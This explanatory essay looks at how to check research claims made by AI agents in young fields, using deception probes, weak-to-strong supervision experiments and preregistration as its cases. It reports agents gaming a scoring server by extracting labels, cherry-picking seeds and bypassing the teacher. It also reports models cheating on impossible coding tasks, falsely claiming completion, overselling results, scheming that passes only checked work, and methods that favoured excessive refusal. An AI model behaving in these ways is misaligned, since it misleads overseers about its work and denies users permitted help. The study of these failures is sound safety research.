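# Checking AI-produced research claims in fields without settled theory or known answers

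## Why some research claims cannot be checked against a known answer

A research agent is an AI system that plans, runs and writes up research with little human direction. Most combine a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with tools for searching the literature, running code and drafting papers. AI companies already use them in their own research. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes as able to carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's agents were by then producing more than three days of research output for every day its human staff worked.

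People still have to decide which of these results to believe. They usually rely on peer review, which is increasingly overwhelmed, according to *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment* (Thais, Trotta and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites an analysis that found over 100 invented references in 51 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. A reviewer can easily expose an invented reference by looking it up. Many research claims can't be checked this way, and how much there is to check them against depends largely on the field.

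Mathematics is the most favourable field for checking AI-produced claims. In September 2026 Anthropic's model Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, produced the first complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer has checked from beginning to end (Anthropic, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*). A proof assistant, the program that checks such a proof, rejects any step that does not follow, so nobody needs to trust Claude or know how it found the argument. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement is Fermat's theorem, but this takes much less work than reading the proof. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of AI systems that do research, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) call formal proof the purest case of work with a built-in verifier, and ask what takes the verifier's place in domains that have none.

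Some research claims lack ground truth, which is an answer that people know independently of the research and can score it against. One example is the claim that some pattern of brain activity marks conscious experience. Researchers can compare the pattern with what people report, but theorists disagree about whether someone can have an experience without being able to report it, so a mismatch might be evidence against the claim or against the report. A claim that a language model intended to mislead its user has a similar problem, because researchers have a record of what the model wrote but not of what it intended.

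### Fields without a shared paradigm

The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn described such fields in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In his account, a mature science has a paradigm, a set of exemplary achievements that the whole community accepts as models of good work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, a paradigm gives scientists new puzzles, ways to approach them, and a standard for measuring proposed solutions. Before a field has a paradigm, in what Kuhn sometimes called its pre-paradigm period, competing schools use different procedures, theories and even metaphysical assumptions, and they spend much of their energy arguing over fundamentals. The period ends when one school solves a shared problem so impressively that members of the other schools join it.

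The main difficulty in checking a result in a young field is the lack of agreed measures and background theory. According to a 2024 essay on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for research on the internals of neural networks, mature fields have settled on summary statistics whose pitfalls are well known. Researchers in young fields do not yet know which statistics to use, and a respectable-looking number can mislead them. They also lack an agreed theory for judging which results should be surprising and which alternative explanations an experimenter must rule out, so two competent reviewers can read the same paper and ask for different control experiments.

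Finally, a pre-paradigmatic field has few decisive tests, because a test can settle a dispute only if both sides agree beforehand on what each outcome would mean. In interpretability, the study of neural networks' internals, whether a claim can be tested decisively depends on its size. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) compared the field to Kuhn's pre-paradigm stage, with no consensus on what to study, by what methods, or how to evaluate the results. It recommended studying circuits, small groups of connected units inside a network. A researcher who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its connections will change, and can then make the edit to check the prediction. But as the paper acknowledged, a statement about a circuit covers far less than a statement about how the whole model behaves, and "this model intends to deceive" is a statement about the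 whole model.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Kuhn's term applies to whole fields, but an overseer has to judge particular pieces of work. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) draw a finer distinction, based partly on one by the alignment researcher Jan Leike. They ask what happens when AI agents take over alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend.

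A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. A fuzzy task has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people are good at judging whether a picture shows a bus, even though nobody can specify the exact criteria. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement of it is systematically flawed. Adding reviewers helps if their errors are random, but it doesn't remove a bias they share, and an agent trained on their verdicts will learn that bias.

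The categories lie on a spectrum, and a task that looks crisp can have fuzzy parts. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that searches a model for bad behaviour. Running the search is routine programming, but the agent also decides which behaviours to look for, what situations to put the model in, how to interpret ambiguous responses and what to include in the summary. Checking that the code runs does not check any of these decisions.

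Human scientists have always faced questions whose answers are hard to check, and have often got them wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues argue that expert consensus was a poor guide to the truth in this case, but that physics recovered because people kept building on hypotheses and discarding the ones that failed. They add that this process works less well where hypotheses are hard to verify, as in psychology.

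### Why an agent's errors may be harder to spot

Human research may have the same weakness, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents change the kind of error that goes undetected as well as the number of errors, even when no agent is trying to sabotage anything.

Their first reason is optimisation pressure. Developers train agents partly on human approval, and that training removes the errors people notice. Suppose reviewers receive 100 flawed papers and would catch the flaws in 80 of them. If training eliminates nine in ten of the catchable flaws and none of the others, 28 flawed papers remain, of which reviewers catch 8 and miss 20. The agent has improved, but anyone who estimates reliability from the errors caught will think the work is ten times better than it was, even though the number of missed errors has not changed. If training also rewards making flaws inconspicuous, that number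 can rise.

Agents may also make mistakes unlike those humans make, which reviewers therefore do not look for. An agent that builds a test of whether a model is scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal, might name the file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a human reviewer would be unlikely to check for it. Later, agents may offer arguments that rest on concepts people do not have and cannot follow, and reviewers could not find the flaws in these however carefully they read. A large volume of research makes these problems worse because reviewers have less time for each piece. Agents that share the same training may also tend to make the same mistakes, which becomes a problem when someone combines many findings.

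The claim that agents make more undetected errors than people do on fuzzy tasks is plausible, but it is an extrapolation from how developers train them, and almost by definition nobody can confirm it by counting the errors. Agents certainly misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own tests from April 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished such a task in 29% of samples. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, also from April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt describes models that oversell results and play down problems, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. But people caught these errors, often because the task was defined clearly enough to expose them.

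An error that slips past review often comes to light when someone relies on the result and it fails. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, points out that some claims cannot be checked this way, because there is often a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but patients may die if it fails. An experiment in a petri dish is safe but may not predict what happens in a patient. Capabilities research has a fairly comfortable range of options between these extremes, because a bad idea eventually leads to a disappointing benchmark score. Alignment research may not have such options, because nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then correct the theory. This obstacle is separate from fuzziness. Many claims in psychology are fuzzy but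 safe to act on, and a failed replication does little harm beyond lost money and embarrassment.

### Judging the output and judging the process

Carlsmith's April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the finished work, from process-focused evaluation, which examines whatever produced it. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can try to follow the physics, or can ask who wrote it and how it was reviewed. Most real judgements use both. A detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob probably couldn't invent a story that good. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. A manager's code review may catch accidental bugs and miss deliberately hidden ones, but it is good enough if the manager has reason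 to think the programmer is not hiding any.

Grounds of the second kind are weak for AI systems. A scientist who fabricates data risks reputation and career, as Thais and colleagues note, and an AI system risks neither. Carlsmith sees two substitutes. One is to study how an agent behaves on problems people can check and infer from this how it will behave on problems they can't. The other is to look inside the model for signs of what it is trying to do. Both become unreliable if the agent is scheming, because it could behave well only where it expects someone to check.

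Carlsmith still thinks adequate evaluation may be feasible, for reasons that depend on the type of research. In what he calls "number go up" work, evaluators check whether some metric improved. In normal science, a phrase he uses more loosely than Kuhn did, they face fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was good and whether its interpretation fits the other data. But experiments and mathematics constrain the answers, and humans have a good track record. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or speculation about the long-term future, people can only think and argue, and their track record is much weaker. He counts a large part of alignment research as normal science with unusually good experimental tools, since researchers can inspect and alter a neural network and repeat an experiment at computer speed.

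His other reasons build on that one. If agents can do empirical work that people can evaluate, they can do a great deal of it on evaluation itself, for instance by planting mistakes in arguments and measuring which review methods help people find them. Commercial pressure should also help, because companies that want AI to do biology or product design need to tell good work from bad too. His standard is work at the level of the best human experts, which human experts already judge, though he grants that they disagree about which existing alignment research is good. He also grants that solutions from other industries may come too late, and that combining experiments into an overall case for a system's safety takes judgement.

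That last concession brings him close to Bowkis and colleagues. He is optimistic mostly about people's ability to evaluate an experiment, while they are pessimistic mostly about what people then conclude from it. A research claim involves both, so it helps to consider each part separately.

### Four layers of a claim

A reader who accepts an empirical research claim accepts at least four things:

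1. **The agent did the work.** It ran the experiments it describes, on the data it describes, and reported what came out.
2. **The analysis is sound.** The steps from raw data to headline result contain no mistakes, and the result does not hang on one arbitrary choice among several reasonable ones.
3. **The result supports the hypothesis.** Some other explanation would not have produced the same result just as easily.
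4. **The interpretation is right.** The words of the conclusion fit the thing that the experiment measured.

Each layer depends on the ones above it. If the agent never ran the experiment, the remaining questions do not apply, but the agent can still draw the wrong conclusion from an honest and competent experiment. The checks also tend to become less clear-cut further down the list.

The discussion from here on uses an invented example, in which a research agent reports that it has trained a probe on a language model. A probe is a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input, which are the numbers the network computes while it processes text. The usual kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to give a score. The agent trained its probe on transcripts labelled "honest" or "deceptive", and the probe separated the two groups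 almost perfectly on new transcripts. The agent concludes that the probe detects when the model intends to deceive.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites real claims of this type, in which published probes reach an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on strategic deception. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive example higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

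If logs are available, a reviewer can use them to check whether the agent did the work, including whether it trained this probe and whether the fresh transcripts were really fresh. Of the 24 runnable research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with released code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces that a reviewer would need to reproduce a run.

Whether the analysis is sound depends on details such as which network layers the probe reads, which transcripts the agent discarded as ambiguous, and whether the test data included near-copies of the training transcripts. A competent reviewer can find outright errors in these details, but will find it harder to see how many other reasonable analyses the agent could have run and what they would have shown.

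Results from existing probes have not always supported the hypothesis that the probes track truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) took eight probes from earlier work on truth, lying and deception, and built three tests that separate truth from something that normally accompanies it. In one, a model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer appears in the wrong format, as (13), and a false one in the right format, as [11]. A probe should score the true answer higher if it tracks truth, but the false one higher if it has learned to track obedience to instructions instead. The other tests separated truth from how likely the model was to produce a response and from the beliefs of a character it was playing. All eight probes failed at least one test. A new probe, which the researchers trained partly on answers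 that conflict with instructions, passed all three, so this kind of fault can be fixed once somebody has thought of the rival explanation. We cannot tell from the invented agent's near-perfect score whether it considered any rival explanations.

The interpretation is the hardest part to check, because the agent's conclusion is a claim about intent. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome, and they doubt that the usual "deceptive" transcripts contain it. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may only have a reflex, and one told to act as a dishonest character may be playing a part. Instructions also sometimes seem to change what a model believes. When the researchers told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen,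 a different company's model, they found it very hard to convince it otherwise, so its false statements about itself may have been sincere, in whatever sense the word applies.

Failures can also be misread. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, probes trained only on cases where the model complied with instructions scored near zero when the model was deceptive, but probes trained on both kinds of case read the same network perfectly. Someone who saw only the first result could wrongly conclude that the network no longer represented the truth.

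Smith and colleagues concluded in November 2025 that researchers had no set of examples they could confidently label as strategic deception. They acknowledged that a probe trained on simpler cases might also work on strategic deception, but without such examples, nobody could show that it did.

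## Choosing a measurable stand-in for what cannot be measured

A researcher who has no trustworthy examples of strategic deception has to measure a stand-in, or proxy, which is something measurable used in place of the property of interest. The invented agent measured how well a probe separates two sets of labelled transcripts. Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment research depends on stand-ins throughout, because direct tests are too dangerous. Researchers instead use honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and probes, then judge how far the results apply to the model they are worried about. An overseer should look at the choice of stand-in before looking at any results, because even careful work on the wrong quantity doesn't answer the researcher's original question.

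### Construct validity

Psychologists met this problem early because nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) calls such an attribute a construct, meaning that researchers postulate it and assume it affects how people perform on a test. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the intended property. Researchers have to assess it when no available criterion is good enough to define the property. An employer can check a hiring test against later job performance, but a psychologist has no equivalent record of how anxious people are.

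Their main example is an imaginary test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam (0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one). That number needs no interpretation if the test is only used to predict sweating. But if someone says the test measures proneness to anxiety, it might instead measure ambition, because ambitious students might sweat at failure too. So the psychologist looks for other evidence. Scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Patients with an anxiety diagnosis score higher than people without one. Scores have almost no relationship with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. None of these facts would be enough alone, but together they match what a theory of anxiety predicts, including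 where it predicts no relationship.

This method works only if the test's users share a theory. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another who also includes repressed hostility. Evidence that persuades the psychologist with the broader definition that a test measures aggressiveness will persuade the other that it does not. Similarly, in deception research, if one reviewer counts a lie told in role-play as deception and another doesn't, only the first can accept the invented agent's result.

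A field can begin with a poor measure and improve on it. People first judged temperature by touch. The height of a mercury column roughly agreed with touch, different observers got the same reading from it, and it gave nearly the same melting point for a given material each time. Later the kinetic theory of heat explained why mercury expands. By then scientists trusted the thermometer more than touch, even though they had first trusted it because it agreed with touch. They could start without ground truth, but they needed regularities that anyone could reproduce.

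Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychology researchers test construct validity the way Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. He adds that without valid measures, even results that replicate are uninformative.

### What optimisation does to a measure

A measure that tracks a property well tends to become less reliable once people try to raise the score. This is known as Goodhart's law. Cronbach and Meehl argue that a mental test may still be a good measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves pupils' schoolwork along with their scores, but that it is a poor one if coaching improves only their test-taking.

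A score nearly always depends on things besides the property it stands in for, such as familiarity with the format of the questions. Among pupils who have not prepared, differences in ability may explain most of the differences in scores. But a pupil who wants a higher score will take the easiest way to get it, which may be to practise the format. A validation study on unprepared pupils is then a poor guide to the coached ones. Research agents make this worse because they can try hundreds of ways to raise a score in a few days, so a stand-in that worked adequately for human researchers may be unreliable when agents use it.

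### The automated weak-to-strong researcher

Anthropic ran an experiment in 2026 that shows both how much agents can do with a measurable target and how they exploit it. The research problem was weak-to-strong supervision, which Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced at OpenAI. They wanted to know how people could train models more capable than themselves, and studied an analogy in which a small model takes the place of the human. They first trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. Then they trained a large model on those flawed labels. Finally they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find the best it could do. Their measure of success, performance gap recovered (PGR), compares the three:

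PGR = (weak-to-strong performance − weak performance) / (strong ceiling performance − weak performance)

Suppose the small teacher gets 60% of questions right and the large model gets 80% after training on correct answers. If the large model gets 75% after training on the teacher's labels instead, it has recovered 15 points of the 20-point gap, a PGR of 0.75. Its PGR would be 0 if it only matched the teacher, and negative if it did worse.

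Burns and colleagues hoped that a large model would already contain most of the knowledge it needed, so a weak teacher would only have to draw it out. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half the gap under a teacher at the level of GPT-2, and nearly 80% when training also reinforced confidence in its own predictions. Results were much poorer when models predicted which chatbot replies people prefer.

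*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) gave this problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher and student were small open models with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, and the main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Each agent had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting direction. The agents chose their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared findings and code on a forum. They could not see the correct labels, so to score a method, an agent sent its predictions to a remote server, which returned the PGR.

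Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a best PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 hours of agent time in total at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour. The comparison was uneven because the humans were tuning known methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that unlimited submissions effectively let the agents tune their methods to the test set. But neither advantage could plausibly account for most of the difference.

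The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem:

- In the maths task, which was to judge whether a solution was correct, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, and ignored the teacher.
- In the equivalent coding task, agents ran the code against tests of their own and read off the answer. They also worked out which solutions came from the same language model, and which of those models tended to be right.
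- Some agents trained with many random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that fix the chance elements of training, kept the luckiest result and built on it.
- Agents extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. They used this on the five examples they were least sure of.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found others. Capping submissions helped only when the limit was as strict as about ten submissions in hundreds of hours. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work, states that the researchers detected and disqualified these entries.

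The researchers then tried the agents' two best methods from the chat task on maths and coding, changing only their settings. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The second method scored 0.75 on maths, but on coding it made the student worse. It relied on the student's own untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It raised the score on the held-out evaluation by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes this method as the agents' most effective, while the technical report describes it as one of the top performers, with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. The researchers suspect they extracted the larger model's preferences too crudely, and they tested only this one idea. They also conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features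 of the particular models and data the agents used to develop them.

### What a score can and cannot settle

These results are strong evidence that agents can already do useful research at low cost when the work has a trustworthy score. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from having ideas to designing evaluations. A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), supports their conclusion. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods against ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Each agent had to improve results on three to five benchmarks at once, and its method scored zero overall if even one benchmark did not improve. For each of the ten behaviours, the top method also improved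 results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

Chen and colleagues found that a gain on one benchmark did not always carry over to others for the same behaviour. They gave one team a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing. The team's winning method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark, but on two other prompt injection benchmarks it closed 2.0% of the gap and widened it by 11.9%. On one jailbreak benchmark, the methods that closed most of the gap tended to make the model refuse harmless requests as well. Methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed, so choosing methods by their benchmark score alone would have favoured excessive refusal.

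Several benchmarks can share a fault. MASK, which Chen and colleagues give as an example of a public benchmark for deception, pressures a model to contradict what it knows. In one scenario, the model plays a secret service agent who must answer the president about a security breach. When Smith and colleagues gave this scenario to Gemini 2.5 Pro, it replied with stage directions about its posture and gaze, as if writing fiction. When they asked the same model who would be likely to write such prompts, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher. A training method might improve scores on every benchmark of this kind by changing how a model plays characters. Chen and colleagues limit their results to failures that existing benchmarks or automated audits can measure.

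A more basic limitation of performance gap recovered (PGR) is that calculating it requires correct answers, both to score the student and to train the ceiling model. Burns and colleagues note that nobody will have those answers for tasks that only superhuman models can do, which are the tasks they devised the analogy to study. A PGR of 0.97 therefore shows only that a method worked on tasks with known answers.

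### Training on easier tasks

Anthropic hopes to move from such tasks to fuzzier ones. If agents found weak-to-strong methods that worked across many domains, developers could use those methods to train agents to judge work that people judge badly. This is one version of a wider proposal to train agents on tasks people can supervise and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks people can't supervise.

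Bowkis and colleagues give the example of designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. An easier task is to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because developers can check every prediction. The skill might well carry over, since both tasks require understanding what drives a model's behaviour. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, an agent can predict their results perfectly and still not know how to recognise an honest model. Finding out whether it knows requires people to judge the experiments it designs, and they are unreliable at this, so their approval would not show that it does.

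Bowkis and colleagues argue that models' success so far at fuzzy tasks such as writing is little evidence of how well they will do on hard-to-supervise tasks, because people are good judges of writing and so developers could train for it directly.

A good enough theory could predict when skills carry over, so that nobody would have to check each case. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization (2025)* takes a step toward one by deriving upper and lower limits on the error of a stronger student model that learns from a weaker teacher. In one setting, it proves that the student must beat its teacher by at least the amount by which the two disagree. However, the proof needs certain assumptions, and the limits depend on how accurate the teacher is and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. Nobody knows either quantity when the teacher is a person judging a hard-to-supervise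 task.

Researchers can also practise on problems whose answers they know but withhold. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't, and research problems solved after the model's training data ended. Either would show how often a skill carries over, though only for problems that somebody could solve. Burns and colleagues give two reasons the untested cases may be harder. A model may imitate human mistakes more easily than a small model's mistakes, and its training text contains many human-level answers but no superhuman ones. The remaining option is to make people better judges of the hard task, for example by breaking it into smaller questions.

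*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that train on easy labelled examples, such as comparisons of two numbers, and methods that use no labels. It scored both against known answers withheld from the methods. When the task was to classify politicians' statements as true or false, nearly every method sorted them by political leaning instead. In another test, the methods were about as confident about political opinions, which have no correct answer, as about maths. A probe trained only on easy examples detected malicious computer commands fairly well in a model with 70 billion parameters (an AUROC of 0.87), but its AUROC was only 0.67 in a model with 8 billion.

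Contrast-Consistent Search, one of the techniques that did badly on the political statements, looks for a direction in a model's activations along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores. An agent in the Wen experiment built a method around this technique that scored 0.93 on chat replies. The method also used the weak teacher's labels, so it might have done better on the political statements, but its score on chat replies doesn't show that it would. Canavan and colleagues warn that where no ground truth exists, such a failure could go unnoticed until it did serious damage.

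### Testing the deception probe as a stand-in

An overseer who cannot check a stand-in against the property itself can still look for signs that the two have diverged. For the invented agent's probe, a sensible first step is to compare its results with other measures of deception. Agreement is stronger evidence when the measures could go wrong in different ways, so agreement between two probes trained on the same transcripts would be weak evidence. A more independent source is the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If a model writes there that it plans to mislead the user, Smith and colleagues regard the label of deception as generally unambiguous. But a test set that relies on such labels cannot show that the probe detects anything beyond the written plan, and deceptive answers are mislabeled as honest when the model does not write its plan down.

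The overseer could also have a second language model read each transcript and judge whether it contains lies. *The Geometry of Lies (2026)* describes Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models. A language-model judge was the best detector overall on this collection, but it could not detect the lies in one dataset, where the truth depended on what the model itself knew. If the probe and the judge disagreed about those transcripts, the overseer could not tell from the disagreement which was wrong. Cronbach and Meehl saw the same difficulty with any two tests of one construct, because the fault may lie in either test or in the idea of the construct.

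A measure of deception should also give low scores where there is none. The overseer can check this by trying the probe on negative controls, such as honest mistakes and a villain's lines in a story that the user asked for. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for confusing honest mistakes with lies. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the usual kind of probe raises false alarms on responses that are not deceptive, even in simple scenarios.

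The agent's near-perfect score is a reason for doubt. Cronbach and Meehl remark that an item on a children's intelligence test would be suspect if it correlated 0.95 with age, because intelligence and age should overlap only partly. If the agent's "deceptive" transcripts come from a model that developers told to lie, the label shows that the model was given that instruction, and some of the transcripts probably involve no intent to deceive. The results of a probe for intent should then differ from some of the labels. A probe that matches them almost perfectly has more likely learned to detect the instruction, or something correlated with it.

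For this probe, the most informative new setting is one in which nobody tells the model to lie, because models behave differently there. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives (2026)* reports that, in one condition, Gemini 2.5 Flash lied about 9% of the time when it only had an incentive to lie and about 88% of the time when it was instructed to. The unprompted lies also used a narrower range of tactics.

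Tests disagree on whether probes carry over to such cases. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) tested probes on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. A probe trained on instructed lies was perfect on new instructed lies and 89% accurate on spontaneous ones, close to the 93% of a probe trained on spontaneous lies. But when a probe trained on instructed lies also had to name the kind of deception, it recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), which used two Llama models and different data, found much weaker transfer. Its detectors scored 0.90 to 1.00 on instructed deception but only 0.53 to 0.72 on spontaneous deception. The overseer therefore can't assume that the agent's probe will carry over, and should ask for a test of whether it does.

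Even a good result on spontaneous lies would not establish intent. Luikham had a language model label the spontaneous responses by their content, so the labels describe what the tested model told the user, not why. Smith and colleagues suggest a way to get closer to intent, using the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors. Researchers can likewise vary what a model's listener knows or suspects and see whether the model changes its story. Transcripts in which it does would make better positive examples than any the invented agent used.

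Deception may also be more than one property. Natarajan and colleagues found that a single general probe improved on their baseline AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved on it by 0.108. The second figure is inflated because they chose the probes after seeing the results, but it still gives an overseer reason to ask which kind of deception a probe is meant to detect.

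The agent could instead make the narrower claim that its probe detects statements the model believes to be false. Researchers can produce examples of these more easily, though they still have to establish what the model believes. Such a probe could miss deception by omission, and in Luikham's scenarios the model left out facts much more readily than it invented them. The agent's evidence supports only a still narrower claim, that the probe separates transcripts labeled "deceptive" from transcripts labeled "honest" on the model and the kind of prompts the agent tested.

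## Fixing hypotheses and pass conditions before the work starts

Suppose the invented agent wants to make a broader claim, so it tests its probe on lies that nobody instructed the model to tell and gets an AUROC of 0.74. The agent could report this as encouraging transfer to a harder setting, and a sceptic could call it a failure. Neither would be wrong, because nobody set a threshold for success in advance.

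Preregistration is meant to prevent this. Researchers make a dated, public record of their hypotheses and analysis before they see the results. Medicine adopted it first. According to *Forty years of changes in scientific publishing*, an international committee of medical journal editors has required it for randomised trials since 2005. One reason was concern that authors were choosing to report whichever outcomes turned out "significant", meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them. Psychologists followed after learning how many of their findings did not hold up. When a large collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies in 2015, the number with significant results fell from 97 to 36.

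### What researchers write down, and when

*Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) lists what a plan needs before anyone can compare it with the finished study. The plan must state a hypothesis or research question, the variables and how the researchers will measure them, the sample size, the procedure and the statistical model. It must also be time-stamped and posted on a third party's website, where the public can read it and the researchers can't change it. Researchers lock the plan before they collect data or, if the data already exist, before they look at them.

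Plans often have to change, and a change does little harm if readers can see it. In one study that Claesen and colleagues examined, the researchers had planned to test 80 children, recruited 81 by mistake, and said so. For bigger changes, a table of departures from the plan is more useful. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, a 2026 plan for a survey about AI in facial surgery, promises one that lists each registered decision, the change, the reason for it, and the result of the analysis as originally planned. The last item lets readers see whether the change affected the conclusion.

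A registered report adds peer review of the plan. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and over 300 journals now offer it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*. Authors submit their introduction and methods before collecting any data. If the reviewers approve, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the authors follow the agreed methods. After approval, the authors can make only minor changes, with the editor's permission. Unlike ordinary preregistration, this deals with the problem of authors abandoning studies with disappointing results and journals rejecting them.

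Both formats separate confirmatory work, which tests a hypothesis fixed in advance, from exploratory work, which searches data for new hypotheses. The same data can't serve both purposes, because if a researcher notices a pattern in a dataset and then tests for it there, the test will nearly always succeed.

### Whether registration changes the results

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared all 71 registered reports published in psychology by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Leaving out registered reports that directly replicated earlier studies raised the 44% only to 50%.

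A success rate of 96% is too high to believe. Researchers commonly design studies to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, so about a fifth would fail even if every hypothesis were true, as Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Uptake of Preregistration*. It is less clear how much of the gap is due to the format. Authors may choose registered reports for hypotheses they are unsure about, and Scheel and colleagues acknowledge they did not directly test whether the format reduces bias.

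Parapsychology offers an unusual test of preregistration because most scientists think the effects it studies, such as telepathy, do not exist. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, compared studies on a parapsychology registry that opened in 2012 with unregistered studies published in journals over the same period. The registered studies had significant results 16% of the time and the unregistered ones 46.6%. If the effects are not real, the registered studies produced false findings about a third as often.

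Larger studies of ordinary preregistration are less encouraging. *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, by van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar unregistered ones. The preregistered studies had larger samples, averaging 960 participants against 537, but showed no sign of reporting fewer significant results or smaller effects. Bennett and colleagues found a small difference in sports science, where results fully supported the hypothesis in 45% of preregistered papers and 56% of the others.

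One likely reason is that many researchers do not follow their plans. Claesen and colleagues checked 27 studies that had earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Another 11 had plans that were too vague or too hard to identify to compare. Of the 27, two followed their plans completely and one disclosed every departure. The other 24 had at least one departure that they did not fully disclose, most often in the statistical analysis or the rules for excluding data. The journal had not reviewed the plans. In sports science, 69% of the preregistered papers that stated a hypothesis had registered a different one or none. *Preregistration of Psychology Meta Analyses* reports that all 100 of the preregistered meta-analyses it sampled departed from their plans, with a median of eight undisclosed departures.

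The evidence fits the view that a plan constrains researchers mainly when somebody compares it with the paper, as editors do for registered reports. But nearly all of this evidence is observational. *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research*, a review of 105 studies of such reforms, found only five randomised experiments.

### The Protzko retraction

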